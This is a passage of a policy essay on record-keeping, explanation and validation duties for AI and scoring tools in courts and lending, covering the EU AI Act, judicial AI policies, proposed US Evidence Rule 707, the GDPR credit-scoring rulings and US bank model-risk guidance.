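The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on justice covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. This entry clearly covers the assistant in the debt case.

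Recital 61 of the EU AI Act, as published by DATUREX (2024), does not class software for purely ancillary administrative work as high-risk. Examples include anonymising judgments, communication between staff and administrative tasks, none of which affect the outcome of an individual case. Software for arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution is high-risk under the recital when the result has legal effects for the parties. The recital also requires that the final decision remain a human activity.

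*Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation of Judicial Cooperation* explains that the Act has a separate entry for tools that police or other law enforcement authorities use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. If a judge uses such a tool, the entry on justice probably applies. A child-support calculator is not an AI system under the Act, because it only carries out rules that people wrote. A points table like the Public Safety Assessment is harder to classify, because assessors apply it as a fixed rule but researchers derived the points from data.

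Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Vendors decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. The European Commission proposed that vendors who rely on the exemption should no longer have to register their systems in a public database, but legislators rejected this, according to the law firm Cooley. A vendor might well describe a tool that summarises case files as preparatory. But if a summary includes a witness who does not exist, that error can decide the case, so courts should not accept the vendor's description without testing the tool.

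The Act also leaves a gap for general chatbots, because it classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, and their makers do not intend them specifically for judges. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives such a system a high-risk purpose can become responsible as its provider. This could apply to a court that officially adopts a chatbot for legal research. It is much less likely to help when an intern uses one against the rules of the judge's chambers, as happened in New Jersey.

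### What the Act's logs would contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out three purposes for these logs, none of which is to help a party contest a decision. The logs should help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the vendor monitor it after the sale, and help the organisation that uses it monitor how it runs.

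For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the log to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act contains no such list for systems used in courts. A vendor of a court system could log only when a clerk opened a session and received a memo, and argue that this is enough to monitor the product, although nobody could reconstruct the memo from those times.

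Technical standards may eventually specify the contents. Until then, a court that buys an assistant should write its own list into the contract.

The Act's rules on human oversight have a similar weakness, because the overseer of a court assistant does not have to write down what they checked. The clerk who deleted the warning could have been fully trained and still left no trace of the deletion. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret and override the output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the unofficial guide Agent Liability EU. If support includes time, a European court would struggle to defend the four minutes per file that staff in Los Angeles have for default judgments.

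### Six months is shorter than many appeals

Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19, as printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for the vendor's own logs.

The assistant produced the debt memo on 7 April 2026, so a court that kept the log for exactly six months could delete it on 7 October, about five months after the judge dismissed the claim. The lender might have filed an appeal by then, but the appeal judges would probably not have heard it. Real cases can take much longer. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis in August 2013, and the state's supreme court ruled on his COMPAS score in July 2016. A log from the day of sentencing, kept for six months, would have been deleted in February 2014.

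Six months is only the minimum period for keeping a log, and a party has a good argument that the appropriate period for a court's software lasts until nobody can appeal any more. But that argument doesn't help if the log has already been deleted. National legislators or court administrations could avoid the dispute by requiring that the log be kept until the time for an appeal has passed or, if somebody appeals, until the appeal ends.

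Even if a log survives, the lender may not be able to see it, because the Act gives access mainly to public authorities. National regulators supervise most of these systems, and the amended Article 77 requires them to pass documentation to bodies that protect fundamental rights if those bodies need it for their work. The Act gives a losing party no comparable right to read the log, so that party would have to rely on national rules of procedure.

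### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

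An honest answer in the debt case might be that a clerk used an assistant to check the time limit, that the assistant worked from the account statement of 3 March, and that the judge adopted its conclusion. The lender would then know exactly where to look. A vaguer answer, that software helped with legal research and the judge made the final decision, might also satisfy the wording but would be almost useless. Either way, the lender would get the explanation only after the decision, and could use it on appeal but not to correct the mistake beforehand.

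A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that this right to an explanation may have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data protection law already contains a similar right. Court users face a more practical problem if the court kept no record of the system's inputs or outputs, because its explanation will then rest on what the clerk remembers.

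The Act also requires organisations to tell individuals when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. In the debt case, this duty would cover the borrower, who won, but not the lender if it is a company.

### The new dates

The logging and oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including those in courts. The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities to check compliance.

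Some courts could have much longer, because a system already in service on the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, the vendor and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 if the system is intended for public authorities. A court that installs an assistant in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply. Vendors update language models so often that few systems may stay unchanged for that long, though a vendor and a regulator could disagree about which updates count as significant.

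The new regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation (Article 86). Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A court could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so it has nothing to explain. A party could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The second reading fits the purpose of the right better, but judges have not yet chosen between them. Even if people can already request an explanation, the Act does not require courts to keep logs until December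 2027.

### Courts' own policies agree on verification

Most courts outside the EU, and many inside it, regulate their judges' use of AI through internal policies. These policies require a person to check the output.

The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, days after two judges had withdrawn rulings with invented content. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate. The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI, urges extreme caution with novel legal questions, and recommends that users independently verify all AI output. It also reminds users and those who approve the tools that they are accountable for the work. The guidance is advisory, and the office calls it temporary. The office also wants courts to consider defining for themselves which tasks the approved tools may perform.

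England and Wales are stricter. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, came from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning. When Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, he explained that he had been about to do the task himself and knew the answer well enough to recognise an acceptable one. A judge's check is likely to work in those conditions, but they don't hold when AI summarises a file the judge has not read.

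Quebec's 2026 guidelines hold judges fully responsible for every reference they cite, so judges effectively have to look each one up. This should prevent many false citations. But if one gets through, as allegedly happened in the Giroux case, holding the judge responsible does not reveal where the citation came from.

Like the review rules in Judge Wingate's chambers, these duties are not evidence that anyone checked a particular output. The clerk in the debt case verified the dates against the claim form and would have complied with most of these policies.

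### Whether the parties have to know

Policies differ more on disclosure. The US guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether disclosure would be consistent with confidentiality and other duties. A judge who considers these questions and does not disclose has still followed the guidance.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. The judiciary publishes it to promote transparency and open justice. But judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so Judge McNall's postscript about his use of Copilot was voluntary.

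Judge Sarah Smith of Madison County, Illinois, has added to a standing order an explanation of how she uses AI and the limits she sets, the National Law Review reports. AI may help her edit text and summarise material, but decisions remain the product of human judgment. She mainly uses Westlaw's CoCounsel to do research, organise complex cases and find weak points in her rulings. She does not enter confidential information.

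Smith published this statement partly out of fairness. Her earlier order requires lawyers to tell the other side when they have used AI to answer formal written questions, summarise client records or generate evidence, and she thought they could expect the same care from her. But her statement is less specific than the disclosure she requires of lawyers, because it covers her general practice rather than a particular case. A party in her court knows that CoCounsel may have tested the ruling, but not whether it did, what it received or what it returned. Even this general disclosure would have helped the lender, whose lawyer could have asked before the decision which account statement the court was using.

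A duty to disclose in each case might, however, lead parties to appeal over harmless uses, such as grammar correction, and discourage judges from using helpful software. Limiting disclosure to outputs that summarise evidence, propose a result or supply legal grounds would remove much of this problem.

### Few policies require a record

Brazil comes closer to passing the test. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615, a national framework, in March 2025. It allows judges to use language models as an aid if they review the result and remain fully responsible for it. A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention this in the text, but the court's internal system must record it automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

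This rule resolves a common dispute sensibly, because the judge keeps control over what the judgment says and the court can still find every decision that involved the software if a fault emerges. The record itself is less satisfactory, since an entry showing that a judge used AI on 8 May does not include the documents, the question or the raw output. A losing party who reads nothing about AI in the judgment also has no reason to ask for an audit.

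Indian high courts have written their own policies. Kerala's, from July 2025, applies to the state's district courts and requires them to record every use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified its output. Few other policies require evidence of the check itself. If the clerk had described the check in enough detail, such a record would have shown the appeal judges that the clerk compared the memo with the claim form and not with the current account statement.

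Gujarat's more recent policy bans AI for drafting orders and for sentencing but permits it for administration, research and support in drafting, according to *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald. Drafting an order and supporting its drafting are hard to tell apart, and without a record of what the tool returned, nobody could later check whether a particular judge had kept to the permitted use. The article also says that courts increasingly choose among products that a vendor has built on another company's language model, which makes it harder for courts to trace the data and training behind an output.

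The US letter describing the federal guidance does not mention any duty to keep prompts or outputs. The safeguards for England and Wales listed in Scottish Legal News' *England* do not include a log of each use either, but two of them would make one easier to introduce. The first is that judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled. An approved tool runs on an account the judiciary controls, so the judiciary can keep the history, and disabling web access removes a source of text that might change before anyone tries to repeat the query. The second is that a central steering group has to assess every new product before judges can use it, and the group could refuse to approve a tool that does not save its inputs and outputs.

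UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts worldwide in December 2025. It recommends transparency, human oversight and systems that others can audit. The guidelines are not binding, so a party cannot appeal on the ground that a judge ignored them. They are mainly useful as a model for countries that have no policy yet.

Even if the court in the debt case had fully followed any one of these policies, the lender would probably not have received the raw output, including the deleted warning. Kerala's record or Brazil's automatic entry would at least have shown an appeal court that there was output to look for.

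### Proposed Rule 707 and evidence from machines

The policies above govern the tools that judges themselves use. Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would govern output that a party offers as evidence, such as a facial recognition match. Under existing Rule 702, an expert witness who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable. But a party can sometimes avoid this requirement by presenting the output through a witness who only ran the tool. In an abstract posted on the Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

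The version published for comment in August 2025 would have closed this gap by applying the expert test to the machine. If the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party offering it would have to show four things:

1. It will help the judge or jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

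A party that offers an AI-generated estimate of damages now usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). A document is authentic if it is what the program printed. The printouts of branch shortfalls in the Horizon cases were authentic in this sense, but many were wrong.

### Objections from several sides

Many lawyers thought the draft covered too much. It applied to all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of "simple scientific instruments". AAJ (2026), the association of American plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that judges could apply this exception consistently. The committee's note gave a mercury thermometer as an example, although it involves no machine and its reading is very different from a Google Maps search. The association also feared that the rule would make it harder to use location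 data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, according to the law firm Proskauer.

Others thought the draft covered too little, because it would apply only when a party admits that AI produced the evidence. It would not apply to a fake video that a party presents as real. The committee is working on a separate draft for such fakes.

Cost was another concern, because a party with little money may be unable to pay an expert to analyse a complex system, and a richer opponent could use the hearing to cause delay. Vendors may also refuse to reveal error rates and training data. But a party who cannot find out whether a tool works should not be able to use its output against someone else, and the threat of exclusion would give vendors a reason to cooperate.

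The US Department of Justice cast the only vote against publishing the draft rule and later sent a 13-page letter arguing that existing rules are sufficient, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department has an interest in the result because stricter rules might exclude evidence from the federal prosecutions it brings, but others also thought the rule was premature. The civil liberties organisation ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties, especially in criminal cases, are already presenting AI output without experts.

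### The revised draft asks about records

The committee rewrote the rule in response. The new text, set out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. The party offering the output must ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

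The draft note to the rule comes closer to the test of retracing than any of the judges' own policies. Under the note, a court should consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether outsiders have evaluated the system. The court should also consider whether the opposing party has access to the system and knows enough about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the output has not proved it reliable, though an expert can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and how rarely it errs. A low error rate is a reasonable basis for trusting a tool in general, but a defendant cannot use it to determine whether a particular match is an error, so the questions about records would still matter.

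The rule would have limits even if the courts adopted it. The narrower wording covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so an accounting program like Horizon, which adds up transactions, might fall outside it. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not apply to sentencing or bail hearings, so the rule would not help a federal defendant in Loomis's position or one who disputes a pretrial risk score.

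### Back to the committee

The advisory committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to seek a new round of public comment yet. It wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the revised draft at its autumn meeting and advise whether the courts need a rule at all. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules committees, met on 3 and 4 June, took no action on the rule and sent it back for revision and further study.

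The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October to discuss whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, in the words of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bellin's statement that the proposal did not survive public comment is true of the original version, but the committee has not formally abandoned the revised one.

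Bellin would apply the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom. The committee doubted that this rule applies, because its remedy is cross-examining the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. States have not agreed on a solution. For now, a defence lawyer who faces an AI-generated match can ask the vendor what the system kept and whether anyone can reproduce the result. But if the prosecution calls no expert and the vendor refuses to answer, no federal rule clearly requires the judge to exclude the match.

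## Do the same lessons hold for lending decisions and bank models?

A bank that refuses a loan because of a credit score puts the applicant in much the same position as Eric Loomis at his sentencing. A company has calculated a number by a secret method, the bank has relied on it, and the applicant can object only afterwards. To check the number, the applicant needs the same kind of decision record as a defendant does.

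But a lender has different duties from a court. It does not have to be impartial, and it may turn down a reliable borrower because it wants fewer loans of that kind, as long as it doesn't discriminate unlawfully. It publishes no judgments, so refused applicants cannot compare their cases. It may decide thousands of applications a day, many without anyone reading the file. It answers mainly to supervisors, who want to know whether its loans as a whole are sound, while each applicant cares about one decision.

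### When a score counts as the decision

If one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan, each can say the other is responsible. This matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. A company may make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to step in.

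In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the bank alone would have had to explain it, even though only SCHUFA could explain the score.

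This test depends on what lenders do with a score, not on how they describe its role. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, by contrast, accepted a trial judge's statement that the COMPAS score had made no difference. A lender that says its staff make the final decision should be able to produce a record of cases in which they departed from the score. Frequent agreement with the score does not prove that it determined the decisions, as the Dane County trial showed, but a loan officer may have much less other information than a bail judge has.

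### A refusal over ten euros a month

Fourteen months later, the same court decided what a person can demand to know about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK then complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

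The agency had given her only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. This information showed a very good credit standing, yet under the assessment behind the refusal she was not creditworthy even for €10 a month. The explanation may therefore have described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her the contract.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had added nothing since. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her, and the expert listed four things:

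- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the information was true. The Houston teachers had needed other people's data for a similar reason. Here, that data belonged to people whom the GDPR also protects.

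The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list, but she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the agency's system does not excuse it from this duty.

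The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear account of an equally weighted calculation does not meet it if another calculation produced the refusal. The Court held that if the two results did differ, CK can see the profile that the operator received, and that the agency must explain how it arrived at that result. To do so reliably, the agency needs the inputs and the model version from the day of the assessment, more than five years before the judgment.

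The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation states the result of a counterfactual replay. For example, the agency could tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. She could understand this, and an expert could test it by changing that one entry and rerunning the preserved model.

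However, the agency would choose which change to report. If a different age or postcode would also have reversed the result, the sentence about her years at the address would be true but would omit what she might most want to contest. An applicant should therefore be able to name the changes that the agency has to test.

The Court was right that a formula alone explains little to most people. But someone who wants to contest a score needs to check it as well as understand it, and an expert can use the formula to check it. For instance, the published points table for the Public Safety Assessment let a defendant show exactly how much an overlooked jail stay had changed the score.

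The second part of the ruling partly meets this need. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling barred Austria from keeping its rule that trade secrets generally block a request for access. Under such a procedure, the Wisconsin judges would have seen the COMPAS formula. But a judge who reads a formula without expert help may not notice a fault in it, so the Vienna court's decision to appoint an expert is worth copying.

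The ruling did not end CK's case. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the Court answers questions about EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. CK had won her first judgment in 2019, and more than five years later she was still waiting for a proper explanation. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. The AI Act's logging duties, which will also cover the scoring of individual borrowers from December 2027, may at least make the records more likely to survive.

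### The reasons a refused applicant receives in the United States

US lenders must explain a refusal even if the applicant doesn't sue. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender may not say only that the applicant's score was too low, and the reasons must describe factors it actually considered or scored.

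Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it, and the notice for 25 months. This is more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs. However, the rule does not expressly mention the model version.

With a points system, a lender can work out the reasons by comparing the applicant with other people. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two groups for this comparison, among others: applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum, and all applicants. In this invented example, the minimum is 200 points:

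| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 55 | 60 | −5 | 85 | −30 |
| Share of card limit used | 25 | 50 | −25 | 50 | −25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | −20 | 35 | −20 |
| Income | 50 | 40 | +10 | 45 | +5 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 20 | −5 | 25 | −10 |
| Total | 160 | 205 | −45 | 240 | −80 |

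If the lender gives two reasons and compares the applicant with those who barely passed, the notice will list high card use and a short credit history. If it compares the applicant with all applicants instead, the notice will list missed payments and high card use. The model, the data and the refusal are the same in both cases, and both notices are accurate. With four reasons, the two notices would list the same factors, but the applicant still wouldn't know which mattered most.

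Neither notice tells the applicant how to get the loan. Suppose someone who uses less than 30 percent of their card limit gets 55 points for that factor. If the applicant pays off enough debt to reach that level, the total rises by 30 points to 190, and the lender refuses again. If the applicant also stops applying for credit until the recent applications no longer count, that factor might rise from 15 to 30 points, and the total of 205 would be enough. But neither notice lists recent applications among its two reasons. The kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested would have been more useful here, because it describes what would have changed the result.

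More complex models have no column of points to compare, but lenders can estimate how much each factor contributed, for example with the Shapley value. This method also compares the applicant with some typical person, so the lender's choice of that person can still change the reasons. If a language model assessed the application, the lender should take the reasons from counterfactual replays rather than from the model's own explanation.

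A notice can also state the factors behind a refusal accurately without revealing that one of them is based on a mistake. "Missed payments" may refer to a debt that belongs to somebody with a similar name, and the notice does not have to include the entry behind that factor. If the lender used a credit report, however, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the refused applicant get a free copy from the agency that supplied it and dispute errors. That gives the applicant more help than the defendant in the risk-score example, who had to find the jail record alone. These rights do not cover an income figure that a bank employee typed incorrectly.

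The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has withdrawn its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons, but it has since withdrawn dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must send the notice regardless of this guidance, because the statute and the regulation require it.

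In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a new framework for banks' use of AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting good applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI.

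The first half of this criticism goes too far. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that examiners can rate each AI system partly on whether its outputs can be traced to a rationale that would support an adverse action notice. But a poor rating only places the system in a higher risk category. It does not give the applicant a better explanation, and the framework does not require the independent audits that Better Markets wants.

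### How banks test their models

Long before language models, banks had a procedure that most courts lack for catching bad models. In this procedure, called validation, people who did not build a model test whether it works and where it fails, usually before anyone uses it. US agencies set out detailed guidance on validation in 2011. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

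The new guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. They compare its predictions with what later happened. They also keep monitoring the model, because customers and markets change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

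Suppose a model predicts that 3 percent of 1,000 new borrowers will default, and 50 do. The bank expected 30. If defaults were independent of each other, the number would typically vary by chance by about

√(1000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4.

The result differs from the prediction by nearly four times that much, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. The model may be faulty, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, and the validators have to find out which.

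This comparison leaves out rejected applicants, just as the developers of the Public Safety Assessment had to leave out people who stayed in jail. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. A model can therefore wrongly refuse thousands of reliable applicants and still match the results on the remaining loans perfectly. The bank could lend to a small random sample of people just below the minimum score and see how many repay. However, it has less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for bad loans, because its accounts record the losses on bad loans but not the profit it missed by refusing reliable applicants.

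Validation can also be difficult when a vendor owns the model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still considers it important to validate their products. A bank can test such a model by comparing its own customers' scores with their outcomes, whereas the Houston school district did not audit the scores it bought.

### What changed in April 2026

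The new guidance is much looser than the old one. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, compares the two:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, such as linking their pay to the quality of their work | Enough independence to remain objective |
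| Vendors' models | Evidence of how the vendor developed the model, independent validation and a plan in case the vendor fails | An understanding of the model, monitoring and comparison with outcomes |
| Legal status | Formally non-binding, but with references to what supervisors expect | Explicitly unenforceable |

The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer covers simple arithmetic or software that only follows fixed rules, so it would not apply to an accounting program like Horizon.

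The agencies also wrote that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not do so. A footnote in the guidance similarly leaves supervisors able to act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank's practices unsafe. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its scoring model therefore needs more than the missing validation to criticize the bank.

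Dropping the annual review is defensible, because it adds little for a simple model that nobody has changed and comes too rarely for one that a vendor updates every month. But the fixed date also meant that banks produced a document an examiner could ask for. California still recertifies its child-support calculators, which do basic arithmetic, every year. Federal guidance now calls for less regular checks than that on a large bank's credit model.

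The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. That request was still a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

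The OCC's November framework (OCC, 2026) fills part of the gap. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions, and refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term. Examiners are to judge a system by the harm its failure could do, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced one that only drafts internal text. A court could use the same principle to control a short points table that affects bail more strictly than a language model that corrects spelling.

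Several parts of the framework match what courts need. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that testing a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or a vendor can change it. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records that would let a bank reconstruct significant actions by an AI system. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says a human reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to stop an action, and warns that approving cases in large numbers can make the review meaningless. The staff who check default judgments in Los Angeles have the same problem.

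None of this is binding, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Supervisors can still ask banks hard questions in private. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by October they wanted to know whether banks can track and audit the decisions of AI agents. But examiners' findings are generally confidential, so a refused applicant will not learn whether the model had failed its last test. For now, lenders that use language models face firmer legal pressure from the requirement to send adverse action notices, because a lender that kept no record of how it reached a refusal will struggle to give accurate reasons for it.

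### What courts could borrow from validation

A court system could begin with an inventory, which many banks already keep for their models. The inventory would list every tool in use, its version, its permitted purpose and the last test it passed. If a vendor reported a fault, the court could find out which judges had used that version. Several courts in Quebec and the United States could not have made such a list, because judges and clerks were using tools on their own initiative.

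Courts could also adopt banks' use of independent testers with the power to stop a tool. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin responded to the lack of local validation for COMPAS with a warning, whereas a bank's validators could have recommended that nobody use the scores until the tool had been validated locally. Small courts can't employ their own testers, but one unit could serve a whole state, as California's Judicial Council does for calculators. The unit should belong to the judiciary and test the software rather than the judges, or judges may see it as a threat to their independence. Unlike a bank, it should publish its results, because the parties need them to argue about a score.

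The comparison with outcomes is harder to apply in courts than in lending, because a wrong judgment is not followed by an observable event like a loan default. For a summary or a check of time limits, a court can have independent readers examine a random sample of files, as the Los Angeles audit did. For a criminal sentence, people disagree about the right outcome, and testing the software will not settle that disagreement.

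Validation measures how well a model performs across many cases, so even a thorough validation of COMPAS would not have helped Loomis discover a wrongly entered arrest. Courts should therefore treat validation as an addition to the parties' right to contest an output, not as a substitute for it.

### What lenders could borrow from appeal

An applicant who is refused a loan in the United States can correct a credit report and apply again, but has no general right to have another person reconsider the decision. The GDPR provides for human intervention in many automated decisions, but the person who intervenes may look at the same score and confirm it. Unlike that employee, an appeal judge has a record of the case, arguments from someone who knows what might be wrong, and the power to reverse the result.

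A lender could do much of this. It could show applicants the data it used before making a refusal final and give them a few days to correct it. In the invented debt case, a similar step would have revealed the missing payment before the judge dismissed the claim. If the applicant still objected, an employee who had not worked on the application would go through the record, check the disputed entries against their sources and write down a reason for the result.

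The lender may set a strict rule. The reviewer would check only whether the lender applied it correctly to the right person's data, and so would not need to be impartial in the way a judge is. The federal judge in Houston used "accurate" in much the same sense for the teachers' scores. Someone outside the lender would still have to judge whether the rule itself discriminates, since an employee can hardly be expected to declare the employer's policy unlawful.

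Lenders may object that applicants would use the information to manipulate their scores. This is a fair concern about facts that are easy to fake, but a lender should verify those anyway. It is a weak objection to telling someone that their card debt is too high, because paying it off makes them a better risk.

The workload also seems manageable. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, 2 percent of those applicants object and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours, or less than a third of one employee's year. More people would probably object if the process were easy, and some files would take much longer. But the lender would also learn from each reversed refusal, because it could see whether someone its model had rejected repays the loan.

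## Can trading systems and financial AI agents be replayed?

A trading program's order changes prices for everyone else within milliseconds, and nobody can restore the market to its earlier state, whereas a refused borrower can apply again next month.

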